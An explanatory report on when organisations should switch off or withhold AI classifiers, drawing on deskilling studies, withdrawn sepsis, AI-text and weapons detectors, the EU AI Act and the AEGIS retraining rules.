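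Switching the guard's classifier off for the whole night is closer to hiding everything. No image has a label, whether or not it contains a person, so a missing label is no evidence either way, and no other label draws the guard's attention. The risk would return if the system had separate labels for people, vehicles and smoke, and the company hid only the label for people after dark. A guard who saw "vehicle" might then be slower to look for the driver standing beside it. None of these experiments tested a classifier that was off for an entire condition, so the company would have to check how its own guards respond.

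### Withholding advice to keep people's attention

A designer might also withhold good advice, because people stop paying attention to advice that keeps repeating what they already know. Steyvers and Mayer (2025) model this problem mathematically in *When not to help*. In the model, a person makes a series of decisions in familiar and unfamiliar situations, and at each step the AI can give advice or withhold it. The person follows the advice with probability θ, which represents their engagement with the AI, and otherwise decides alone.

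Engagement changes after each decision, at a rate η:

- If the person gets advice but would have been right without it, θ falls to θ(1 − η).
- If the advice prevents a mistake, or the person makes a mistake after ignoring it or without having any, θ rises to θ + (1 − θ)η.
- If the person is right without advice, θ stays the same.

In the main simulations, η is 0.3, and people working alone are always right in familiar situations but only 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. Five pieces of unnecessary advice reduce a fully engaged person's engagement to 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. If the next situation is unfamiliar, they have a 42% chance of being right, compared with 100% if they had stayed fully engaged.

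The AI can't observe θ, so it estimates θ from the situation and from whether the person's decisions turn out to be right. Before each step, it simulates both advising and staying silent, and picks the option that should lead to more correct decisions over time. In an illustrative run of 100 decisions, people were right 91% of the time with this planner, 85% with constant advice and 77% with no advice. In further simulations with the same settings, the figures were 86.6%, 83.6% and 65.1%, so the planner improved on constant advice by only three percentage points. When people were right at most 80% of the time in familiar situations, the planner's best choice was to advise every time.

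In the model, advice is never wrong, so the planner withholds it where the person does well. A reliability map instead identifies conditions where the classifier does badly. If the classifier is right with probability a and the person alone with probability h, the chance of a correct decision at engagement θ becomes θa + (1 − θ)h. At night, the classifier is right with probability 0.70 and the guard alone with probability 0.80, so the chance of a correct decision is 0.70 with full engagement and 0.80 with none. Decisions in those conditions would therefore improve if the guard stopped paying attention to the classifier.

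Steyvers and Mayer have not yet tested the model on people. The model assumes that people know whether they would have been right without the advice, but guards often wouldn't know this. It also keeps each person's unaided accuracy fixed, so it can't represent someone who loses skill by relying on the AI or gains it through practice.

### Withholding the recommendation but keeping the information

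A system can also stop recommending an answer but still organise the evidence. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested this with 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical staff who treat injured children. Each listened to 12 simulated emergencies, based on real ones, and decided whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The spoken reports lasted about 90 seconds each, and participants then had 30 seconds to finish deciding.

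In three of the emergencies, participants had no support. In another three, a display collected the patient's details as the report went on and highlighted abnormal values. In the other six, the display also showed the patient's risk of needing each treatment and, at the end of the report, a recommendation. The researchers controlled the recommendations and made a quarter of them wrong.

Participants' odds of deciding correctly were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no support. With information alone they were 1.26 times as high, but the confidence interval ran from 0.79 to 1.98, so the information may have made no difference. The difference between the two kinds of support was not significant either. Participants took about the same time to decide in all three conditions.

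The recommendations may have helped less than these figures suggest. Participants often made up their minds before the report ended, and in about a third of the decisions they had moved on before the recommendation appeared. Final answers given during the report were right 64% of the time when a recommendation was due at the end, compared with 55% when the same display had none to come. The recommendation was not yet visible, so it can't have caused that difference directly, and the difference may be due to chance. Wrong recommendations did little measurable harm, partly because participants had often already decided. Only two participants' answers changed from right to wrong after a wrong recommendation appeared.

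The experiment does not settle whether the information is still worth showing when the recommendation is withheld. It also measured unaided performance in people who had used the system for minutes at most, and people who have used one for months may perform differently without it.

### Losing help partway through a task

People who have had help, even briefly, can be less ready to work alone when it is removed. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with a chatbot that had been given the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set everyone three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved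 74% and skipped 11%.

Part of that gap came from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. In the second experiment, they screened people with a test before the chatbot was available. The gap shrank but was still statistically significant (71% against 77%), while the difference in skipping was not significant. In an experiment on reading comprehension, people also performed worse after the chatbot was removed.

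People who said they had used the chatbot mainly to get answers later solved 65% of the problems, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who had worked alone. The chatbot users chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in motivation. The people who worked alone had just practised on 11 similar problems, which could explain much of their advantage. Pay did not depend on getting answers right, so professionals with more at stake might give up less easily. Still, a classifier's label is more like an answer than a hint, and a guard who has simply accepted labels all day has had little practice at searching the images.

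People's decisions may be affected by expecting a classifier's help, as well as by having had it before. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite an experiment on breast X-rays in which people detected less when they expected AI support. A guard who doesn't realise that the classifier is off could likewise miss something by treating an unmarked image as cleared. The company should therefore make it obvious on the screen when the classifier is off.

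Evidence on the extra workload is thin. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians rated cases slightly harder when the AI withheld scores (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they had no AI (1.17). Mastrianni and colleagues describe a study by Swaroop and colleagues in which non-experts sometimes saw the AI's recommendation first, sometimes saw it after making their own decision, and sometimes had no AI. Under time pressure, people answered more slowly with this mixture than when the recommendation always came first, and were about equally accurate. If guards respond similarly, a classifier that is only sometimes available could slow them down even on nights when it doesn't make them less accurate, much as drivers need time to take over from an automated car.

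### Detection without AI after months of use

The best-known evidence on longer use comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so doctors regularly worked both with and without it. The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

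Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

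A comparison like this can show that detection fell by more than chance would explain, but not what the same doctors would have found in those months if they had never used AI. The detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as on how well doctors look, and the patients changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjustment can account only for recorded differences. Data from similar centres that did not adopt AI over the same months would have helped to separate the effect of AI from other changes.

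Detection was also lower than before on days when the software was on, at 25.3%. Perhaps the doctors had become less attentive and the software made up for only half of the loss. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the fact that detection of advanced growths did not fall. But advanced growths were rare, and the confidence interval was wide enough to include a fall of about half.

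In a reply to Budzyń and colleagues, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their effort to other parts of the examination instead of losing ability in general. They think this shift becomes unsafe if an institution doesn't preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with the AI off. In their response, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for trials.

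Two other studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese centre that had the software in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the centre introduced the software continued to improve in the rooms without it, and the others stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring, but notes that the study covered a single centre and left out beginners, and that some of its researchers had helped develop the software.

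In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) made a pre-planned comparison of colonoscopies performed before, during and after a period with AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies across the three periods, and the researchers measured the share in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

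| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The inexperienced doctors had benefited from the AI while they had it, but there was no clear sign that the benefit lasted. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes the group's result less certain. For the experienced doctors, the interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The study also had no comparison group without AI.

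Together, the colonoscopy studies make a large and universal loss of skill unlikely, but a hospital can't assume that its own doctors have lost none. Alternating between working with and without AI doesn't guarantee that doctors will keep their skills. Doctors in both Poland and Japan alternated this way, but detection fell in one study and held up in the other.

### Whose unaided performance to measure

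In the Polish figures, whether the AI seems worth using depends on the baseline. Doctors achieved 25.3% with it, compared with 28.4% before it arrived and 22.4% without it in the same later months. The earlier baseline seems to favour switching the AI off, while the later one seems to favour keeping it on. The later comparison is the better guide to what would happen if a centre switched the software off tomorrow, because it involves the same doctors in the same period, but the three-point difference between days with and without AI could easily be chance.

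In the guard's case, a smaller change could reverse the decision. The earlier calculation narrowly favoured switching the classifier off at night, because guards made the right decision 80% of the time without labels and 79.4% with them. But if the 80% came from guards who had never used the classifier, and regular users are right only 77% of the time without labels, switching it off would lower accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. The company therefore has to measure how often regular users are right without labels.

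People's results with a classifier are no substitute for measuring how they perform without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who requested help performed worse in the last phase than their results with the AI had suggested, while those who never requested it performed better. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately.

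The trial with randomly chosen nights, described earlier, would give the right baseline if the guards were regular users and had the same notice and staffing as in normal operation, because their results would then include any effect of the notice, the extra work and their lost practice. The length of each test also matters. Liu and colleagues examined only the first three problems after the chatbot was removed, whereas Pedersen and colleagues followed doctors through many colonoscopies after the AI was removed. A single night without labels may show how guards cope with an interruption, but a company that plans to keep the classifier off every night needs to know how they perform after several weeks, when their skills may have recovered.

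## Who decides to switch a classifier off, and what has happened when they did?

A company may have good evidence that its guards do better without the classifier at night and still leave it on, because nobody has the authority to switch it off or nobody wants the blame for doing so. The table compares four organisations that stopped using a classifier or decided to stop.

| Classifier | Where it was unreliable | Foreseen? | Who decided | Evidence | Replacement |
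|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert, University of Michigan, April 2020 | Patients in the first wave of COVID-19 | No | The hospital's committee for clinical AI | Nurses' reports of too many alerts | None reported |
| Detector of AI-written text, OpenAI, July 2023 | Short texts, code, languages other than English; weak on English too | Yes, at launch | The developer | Low accuracy | None |
| Detector of AI-written text, Nanyang Technological University, from 2027 | Student work in general | Not stated | The university's management | A general judgement, without figures | Assessment based on how students work |
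| Weapons detector, Hempfield Area High School, November 2026 | Students carrying binders, metal bottles or battery packs | Not publicly | The school district | A trial lasting months | The walk-through detector it already had |

### A sepsis alert during the pandemic

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 on their risk of developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) within six hours. At the University of Michigan, a score of 6 triggered an alert. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the hospital's clinical AI committee switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. They attribute these alerts to the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

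Nurses were the first to report a problem. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), the hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient because nurses had said there were too many. Karandeep Singh, who heads the committee and worked on both papers, says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the number of alerts "felt untenable" to the nurses.

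Wong and colleagues later applied the threshold of 6 to the model's scores at 24 hospitals. Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, while alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

Some of that rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day came from an increase in serious illness, an increase in false alarms, or both. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so they can't say which.

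The committee therefore acted on complaints about workload, not on a measured fall in accuracy. That was defensible, since an alert is of little use if the nurse has no time to respond. Neither paper reports how patients fared without the alerts, so it is unknown whether the decision was right for them.

### Two detectors of AI-written text

In January 2023, OpenAI released a classifier that labelled text as likely or unlikely to be AI-written. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, on a difficult set of English texts, it flagged 26% of the AI-written ones and 9% of the human-written ones. A flag therefore multiplied the odds that a text was AI-written by about 2.9 (0.26/0.09). At those rates, if one essay in ten were AI-written, only 24% of flags would be right.

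The same page listed conditions under which the classifier did worse. It was very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters and unreliable on code, and it could not work on highly predictable text, such as a list of prime numbers. It was also significantly worse in languages other than English, so OpenAI advised people to use it only for English. But that restriction could not have made it good, because the figures of 26% and 9% were for English. OpenAI had released the tool partly to learn whether such an imperfect detector was useful. On July 20, 2023, it withdrew the classifier altogether, citing its "low rate of accuracy" but giving no new figures.

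Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore emailed staff in August 2026 to say it would deactivate its AI detector on December 31. Associate vice-provost Tan Seng Chee wrote in the email that such tools "lack empirical validity", according to CNA's *NTU to stop using 'fundamentally unreliable' AI detector from 2027*. NTU will instead ask students to document how they produced their work. Three students had disputed accusations of AI misuse in 2025, but CNA does not report whether the detector played any part.

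Tan's second reason would apply even to a perfect detector. NTU now gives every student access to AI tools and wants them to use AI responsibly, so AI-written text in an essay no longer shows that the student broke a rule. The definition of what the detector was meant to find had changed, as it had at the company that began counting refund requests as complaints.

NTU left the detector on for the rest of the semester and told teachers that its scores were not evidence of misconduct. A teacher who sees a score of 90% then has to disregard it, which automation bias makes difficult. However, the delay in switching the detector off gave teachers time to redesign their assessments.

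### A weapons detector that never took over

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried out CurvePoint's Wi-AI, which looks for concealed weapons by measuring how people and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that it often mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, which might have made Wi-AI the school's main security system, but the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said it was "not near 95%."

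Even 95% accuracy might have been far too low. If 1,000 students without weapons arrived each morning and the system was right about 95% of them, it would raise 50 false alarms before the first lesson. As with rare tumours, a single accuracy figure could be misleading, so the district needed separate targets for false alarms and missed weapons.

TechSpot says the school disabled the detector, while CBS News describes a delayed launch (*Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system*). CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, calls the school a test site and blames unspecified "environmental challenges". The case is probably best understood as a trial that ended before anyone came to depend on the system. The school kept its OpenGate walk-through detectors. The district had used these in its secondary schools for two years and was already buying more for its elementary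 schools, according to WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026).

In a press release that March, CurvePoint (2026) made an optimistic prediction that Wi-AI could monitor entrances even when they were crowded or obstructed, because it doesn't need a line of sight. The items students carried through those entrances also turned out to matter.

### Did anyone act on a prediction?

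All four organisations acted in response to poor performance or doubts about performance. OpenAI had predicted which kinds of text its classifier would handle badly, but it used the prediction to advise users and later withdrew the tool for all text. Michigan's pause came closest to withholding a classifier under a specific condition, but the committee acted only after the alerts had multiplied.

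*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* proposes a trial of a sepsis algorithm in which researchers regularly check results for each group of patients. If the algorithm seems to harm one group, they stop using it for that group and continue with the others. The affected patients get standard care while the researchers retrain the algorithm on data collected during the pause, then reintroduce it. This design withholds the algorithm from a group only after signs of harm appear, and the paper does not report a hospital using it.

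Hospitals could plan further ahead. Finlayson and colleagues' checklist of reasons why a model may fail includes several whose timing a hospital can know in advance, such as a new type of scanner, a new patient record system, a change in diagnostic codes and the flu season. For these, they mostly recommend checking or retraining the model, or using different models at different times of year. They mention temporary deactivation only for unexpected events such as a new disease. But a hospital that knows its scanners will change on Monday could hide the model's output starting that day, until it has checked the model on images from the new scanners.

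Published cases may also make switching a classifier off after a failure look more typical than it is. An organisation that keeps a classifier off wherever it expects failure has no incident to explain, so it has little reason to issue a statement.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems divide responsibility between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under Article 13, the provider's instructions must state the accuracy that the deployer can expect and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. A reliability map would be a natural way to present this information, and OpenAI's list of weak conditions is a simple example of it. The provider may not know about or be able to foresee a weakness that appears only at one hospital, so the deployer still has reason to make its own map.

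Article 14, described earlier, covers the power not to use a system in a particular situation. In the European Commission's text, the provider must build in the means of oversight where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to take, or both. The people in charge must be able to stop the system "in a safe state". For a security classifier, a safe state surely has to include someone watching the images once the classifier stops labelling them.

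Mediocre accuracy at night might not count as a risk under the Act's definition, so it might not trigger the duty to suspend use under Article 26. The article also refers to suspending the system, but doesn't mention suspending it under one condition only. A company could still choose to suspend it that way under Article 14.

The European Commission's text of Article 26 also requires deployers to keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months, which could help with making a map. Someone would still have to add the correct labels, and six months of logs starting in March would contain very little winter fog.

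These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. The delay covers the part of the Act that contains all three articles, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duties now start on December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education, employment and law enforcement, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

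### AEGIS and its separate alarm

The Act does not specify how much worse a classifier must get before someone should act. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) proposes explicit rules for companies that keep retraining their medical AI. Whenever a new batch of data arrives, the software trains a candidate model and separately assesses whether the candidate is fit for release and whether the model already in use is still safe.

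To assess the candidate, the software tests it on a fixed set of held-out cases and goes through four decisions in order:

1. **Reject**, if performance is below a safety floor.
2. **Clinical review**, if performance is only just above the floor, or has dropped below a fixed reference by more than a set tolerance.
3. **Conditional approval**, if the new data differ moderately from the old, or if there is a concern about matters such as fairness. The company can then release the model with closer monitoring.
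4. **Approve**, if the candidate passes every check.

The alarm concerns the model already in use, so it can accompany any of the four decisions. It goes off if that model does too badly on the new cases, if it does much worse on them than on the held-out cases, or if the new data are very different from the old. If the alarm comes with an approval, a replacement is ready, but if it comes with a rejection, hospitals have to choose between a doubtful model and none. To choose well, they would need to know how well their doctors do without the model.

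Afdideh and colleagues tried the rules on 11 rounds of sepsis data. The safety floor was a sensitivity of 0.65, the reference was 0.723 and the tolerance was 0.015. The first six rounds used stable data from one hospital, and each ended in approval. The researchers designed the other five to provoke particular decisions. In the last, they corrupted the data so badly that sensitivity fell to 0.428, which led to a rejection and an alarm. Such rounds can test whether the software follows its rules, but they don't test whether the rules are good.

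A doctor might reasonably ask why, in one pair of decisions, the less sensitive model got less scrutiny. In one round, a candidate with a sensitivity of 0.702 went to clinical review because it was 0.021 below the reference. In the next, a candidate with a sensitivity of 0.697 was approved. Afdideh and colleagues say that the simpler rules would have sent the second candidate to review too, but that the full system defers that check when the alarm is active.

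A more realistic test checked whether the software could detect that data came from a different hospital. The software compares 34 features one at a time and produces a drift score between 0 and 1. With batches of 100 patients, the scores separated the two hospitals perfectly, but no batch reached 0.30, the preset threshold for moderate drift. Only 11% of 200-patient batches reached it, but all 500-patient batches did. There were no false alarms. The score never reached 0.90, the level at which drift alone sets off the alarm, so drift would not have triggered the alarm if a model had been moved to this second hospital.

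The researchers also applied AEGIS to a model that outlines brain tumours. Here, the alarm went off whenever a candidate did worse on the newest batch than the previous candidate had done on its own batch. In one round, the score fell from 0.910 to 0.900. With about 200 scans in each batch, that difference could easily be chance. The alarm also compared successive candidates, so it is weak evidence about the model in use.

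AEGIS has not yet run in a working hospital, and its thresholds are illustrative. Its drift score detects changes in the data but not in what the data mean, so it could miss a change in what a fever indicates. The alarm's other checks could catch that, but only after doctors had established which patients had sepsis. The alarm also applies to the model as a whole. To use it for one condition of use, such as a single ward, a hospital might have to wait for 500 patients from that ward.

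### Who should hold the switch?

The strongest argument for letting front-line users switch a classifier off is that they are present where it is used. Michigan's nurses noticed the change before anyone had analysed the data, and a guard can see fog arriving. However, one person sees few cases and can be misled by a short run of errors. Suppose guards find out which labels were wrong and switch the classifier off whenever it makes three or more errors in a block of ten images. At night, when it is right 70% of the time, they would switch it off after the first block 62% of the time. By day, when it is right 95% of the time, each block has a 1% chance of triggering the rule, but over 80 blocks (800 images) there is a 60% chance that they would switch off a good classifier at least once.

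A supervisor or committee can combine the experience of many users, compare it with records and arrange extra staff. Finlayson and colleagues assign clinicians to report predictions that conflict with their own judgement, and a committee to monitor the model and decide what to do. They also say clinicians should hear what happened to their reports, presumably because people who hear nothing stop reporting. The main drawback is delay. Michigan's alerts continued for at least three weeks after the first COVID-19 patient. A guard working at night can't wait for a committee to meet.

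An automatic rule is faster and treats every shift alike. It works best for conditions that are known in advance and easy to measure, such as darkness. In Wong and colleagues' data, the share of patients with an alert was 9% or 10% in every week before the first COVID-19 case and in the week after it, then rose to 11%, 15%, 21% and 23% in successive weeks. A rule that paused alerts when this share passed 12% would have taken effect in the third week after the first case, perhaps a week or so before the hospital acted. But that threshold is easy to choose in hindsight, and the rule could not have distinguished an outbreak of real sepsis from a rise in false alarms.

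A committee can write the rule for switching the classifier off in the dark and let software apply it, while guards keep the power to switch it off when something unexpected happens. Switching it back on should be harder, and should wait until someone has checked its performance, for instance through shadow running. This arrangement makes sense if people do reasonably well without the classifier. If they do much worse without it, a guard who wants to switch it off should first have to call a supervisor, because a mistaken shutdown could then do more harm than a delay.

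Whoever is responsible for the outcome needs some control over whether the classifier is switched off. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, says hospitals should avoid systems that "transfer liability to clinicians without meaningful control" unless they have formal evidence and governance. A security guard is in a similar position if he has to answer for every missed intruder but isn't allowed to turn off a misleading label.

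### Pressures to keep a classifier on

Switching the classifier off was relatively easy in three of the four cases because it saved people work. Michigan's nurses had fewer alerts to answer, NTU's teachers no longer had to investigate ambiguous scores, and Hempfield's staff avoided frequent false alarms. By contrast, a guard who loses the classifier at night has more work. Organisations may therefore be quicker to withdraw a classifier that raises too many alarms than one that misses things, since users have less reason to complain about alarms they never receive.

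A school shooting in Nashville in January 2025 illustrates the second kind of failure. Antioch High School had software from the company Omnilert that searches camera footage for guns. The software was running but raised no alarm because the gun was never visible to the cameras it monitored, Undark reports in *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). Omnilert responded by recommending that the software be used on all suitable cameras. The school could not have chosen to switch the system off when a gun was out of view, since nobody knew there was a gun. But it could have mapped the places that no monitored camera covered and guarded them in some other way.

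The dispute over who is responsible is about what the company knew and disclosed. A survivor is suing Omnilert, claiming it knew or should have known of "significant operational limitations", according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. Omnilert's chief executive has said the software did not fail to recognise the gun, because the gun was not visible. Both could be true, and it would still matter whether the school understood when it bought the system that the software could not detect a gun that was not visible.

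False alarms don't always lead to withdrawal either. In October 2025, Omnilert's software mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun at a high school in Baltimore County, and police handcuffed a 16-year-old who was waiting with three other teenagers for a ride home after football practice (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). More than a year later, the district still stood by the system, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

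Fear of blame probably encourages people to keep such systems. If a school switches off its detector and a shooting follows, people will question that decision, even if the detector would have missed the gun. Few will hear about the false alarms that the decision prevented. Undark found almost no evidence that AI detectors have prevented shootings in schools.

Money also makes it harder to switch a classifier off. Nashville's school district had approved a $1 million contract for its system, and an official who switches off such an expensive system may seem to be admitting a mistake. Hempfield's choice was easier because CurvePoint had installed Wi-AI for free and will refund what the district paid for the detectors, and the old detectors were still at the door. A security company could ask for similar terms when it buys a classifier, including a lower price for the hours when the company's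 own tests show that the classifier should be off.
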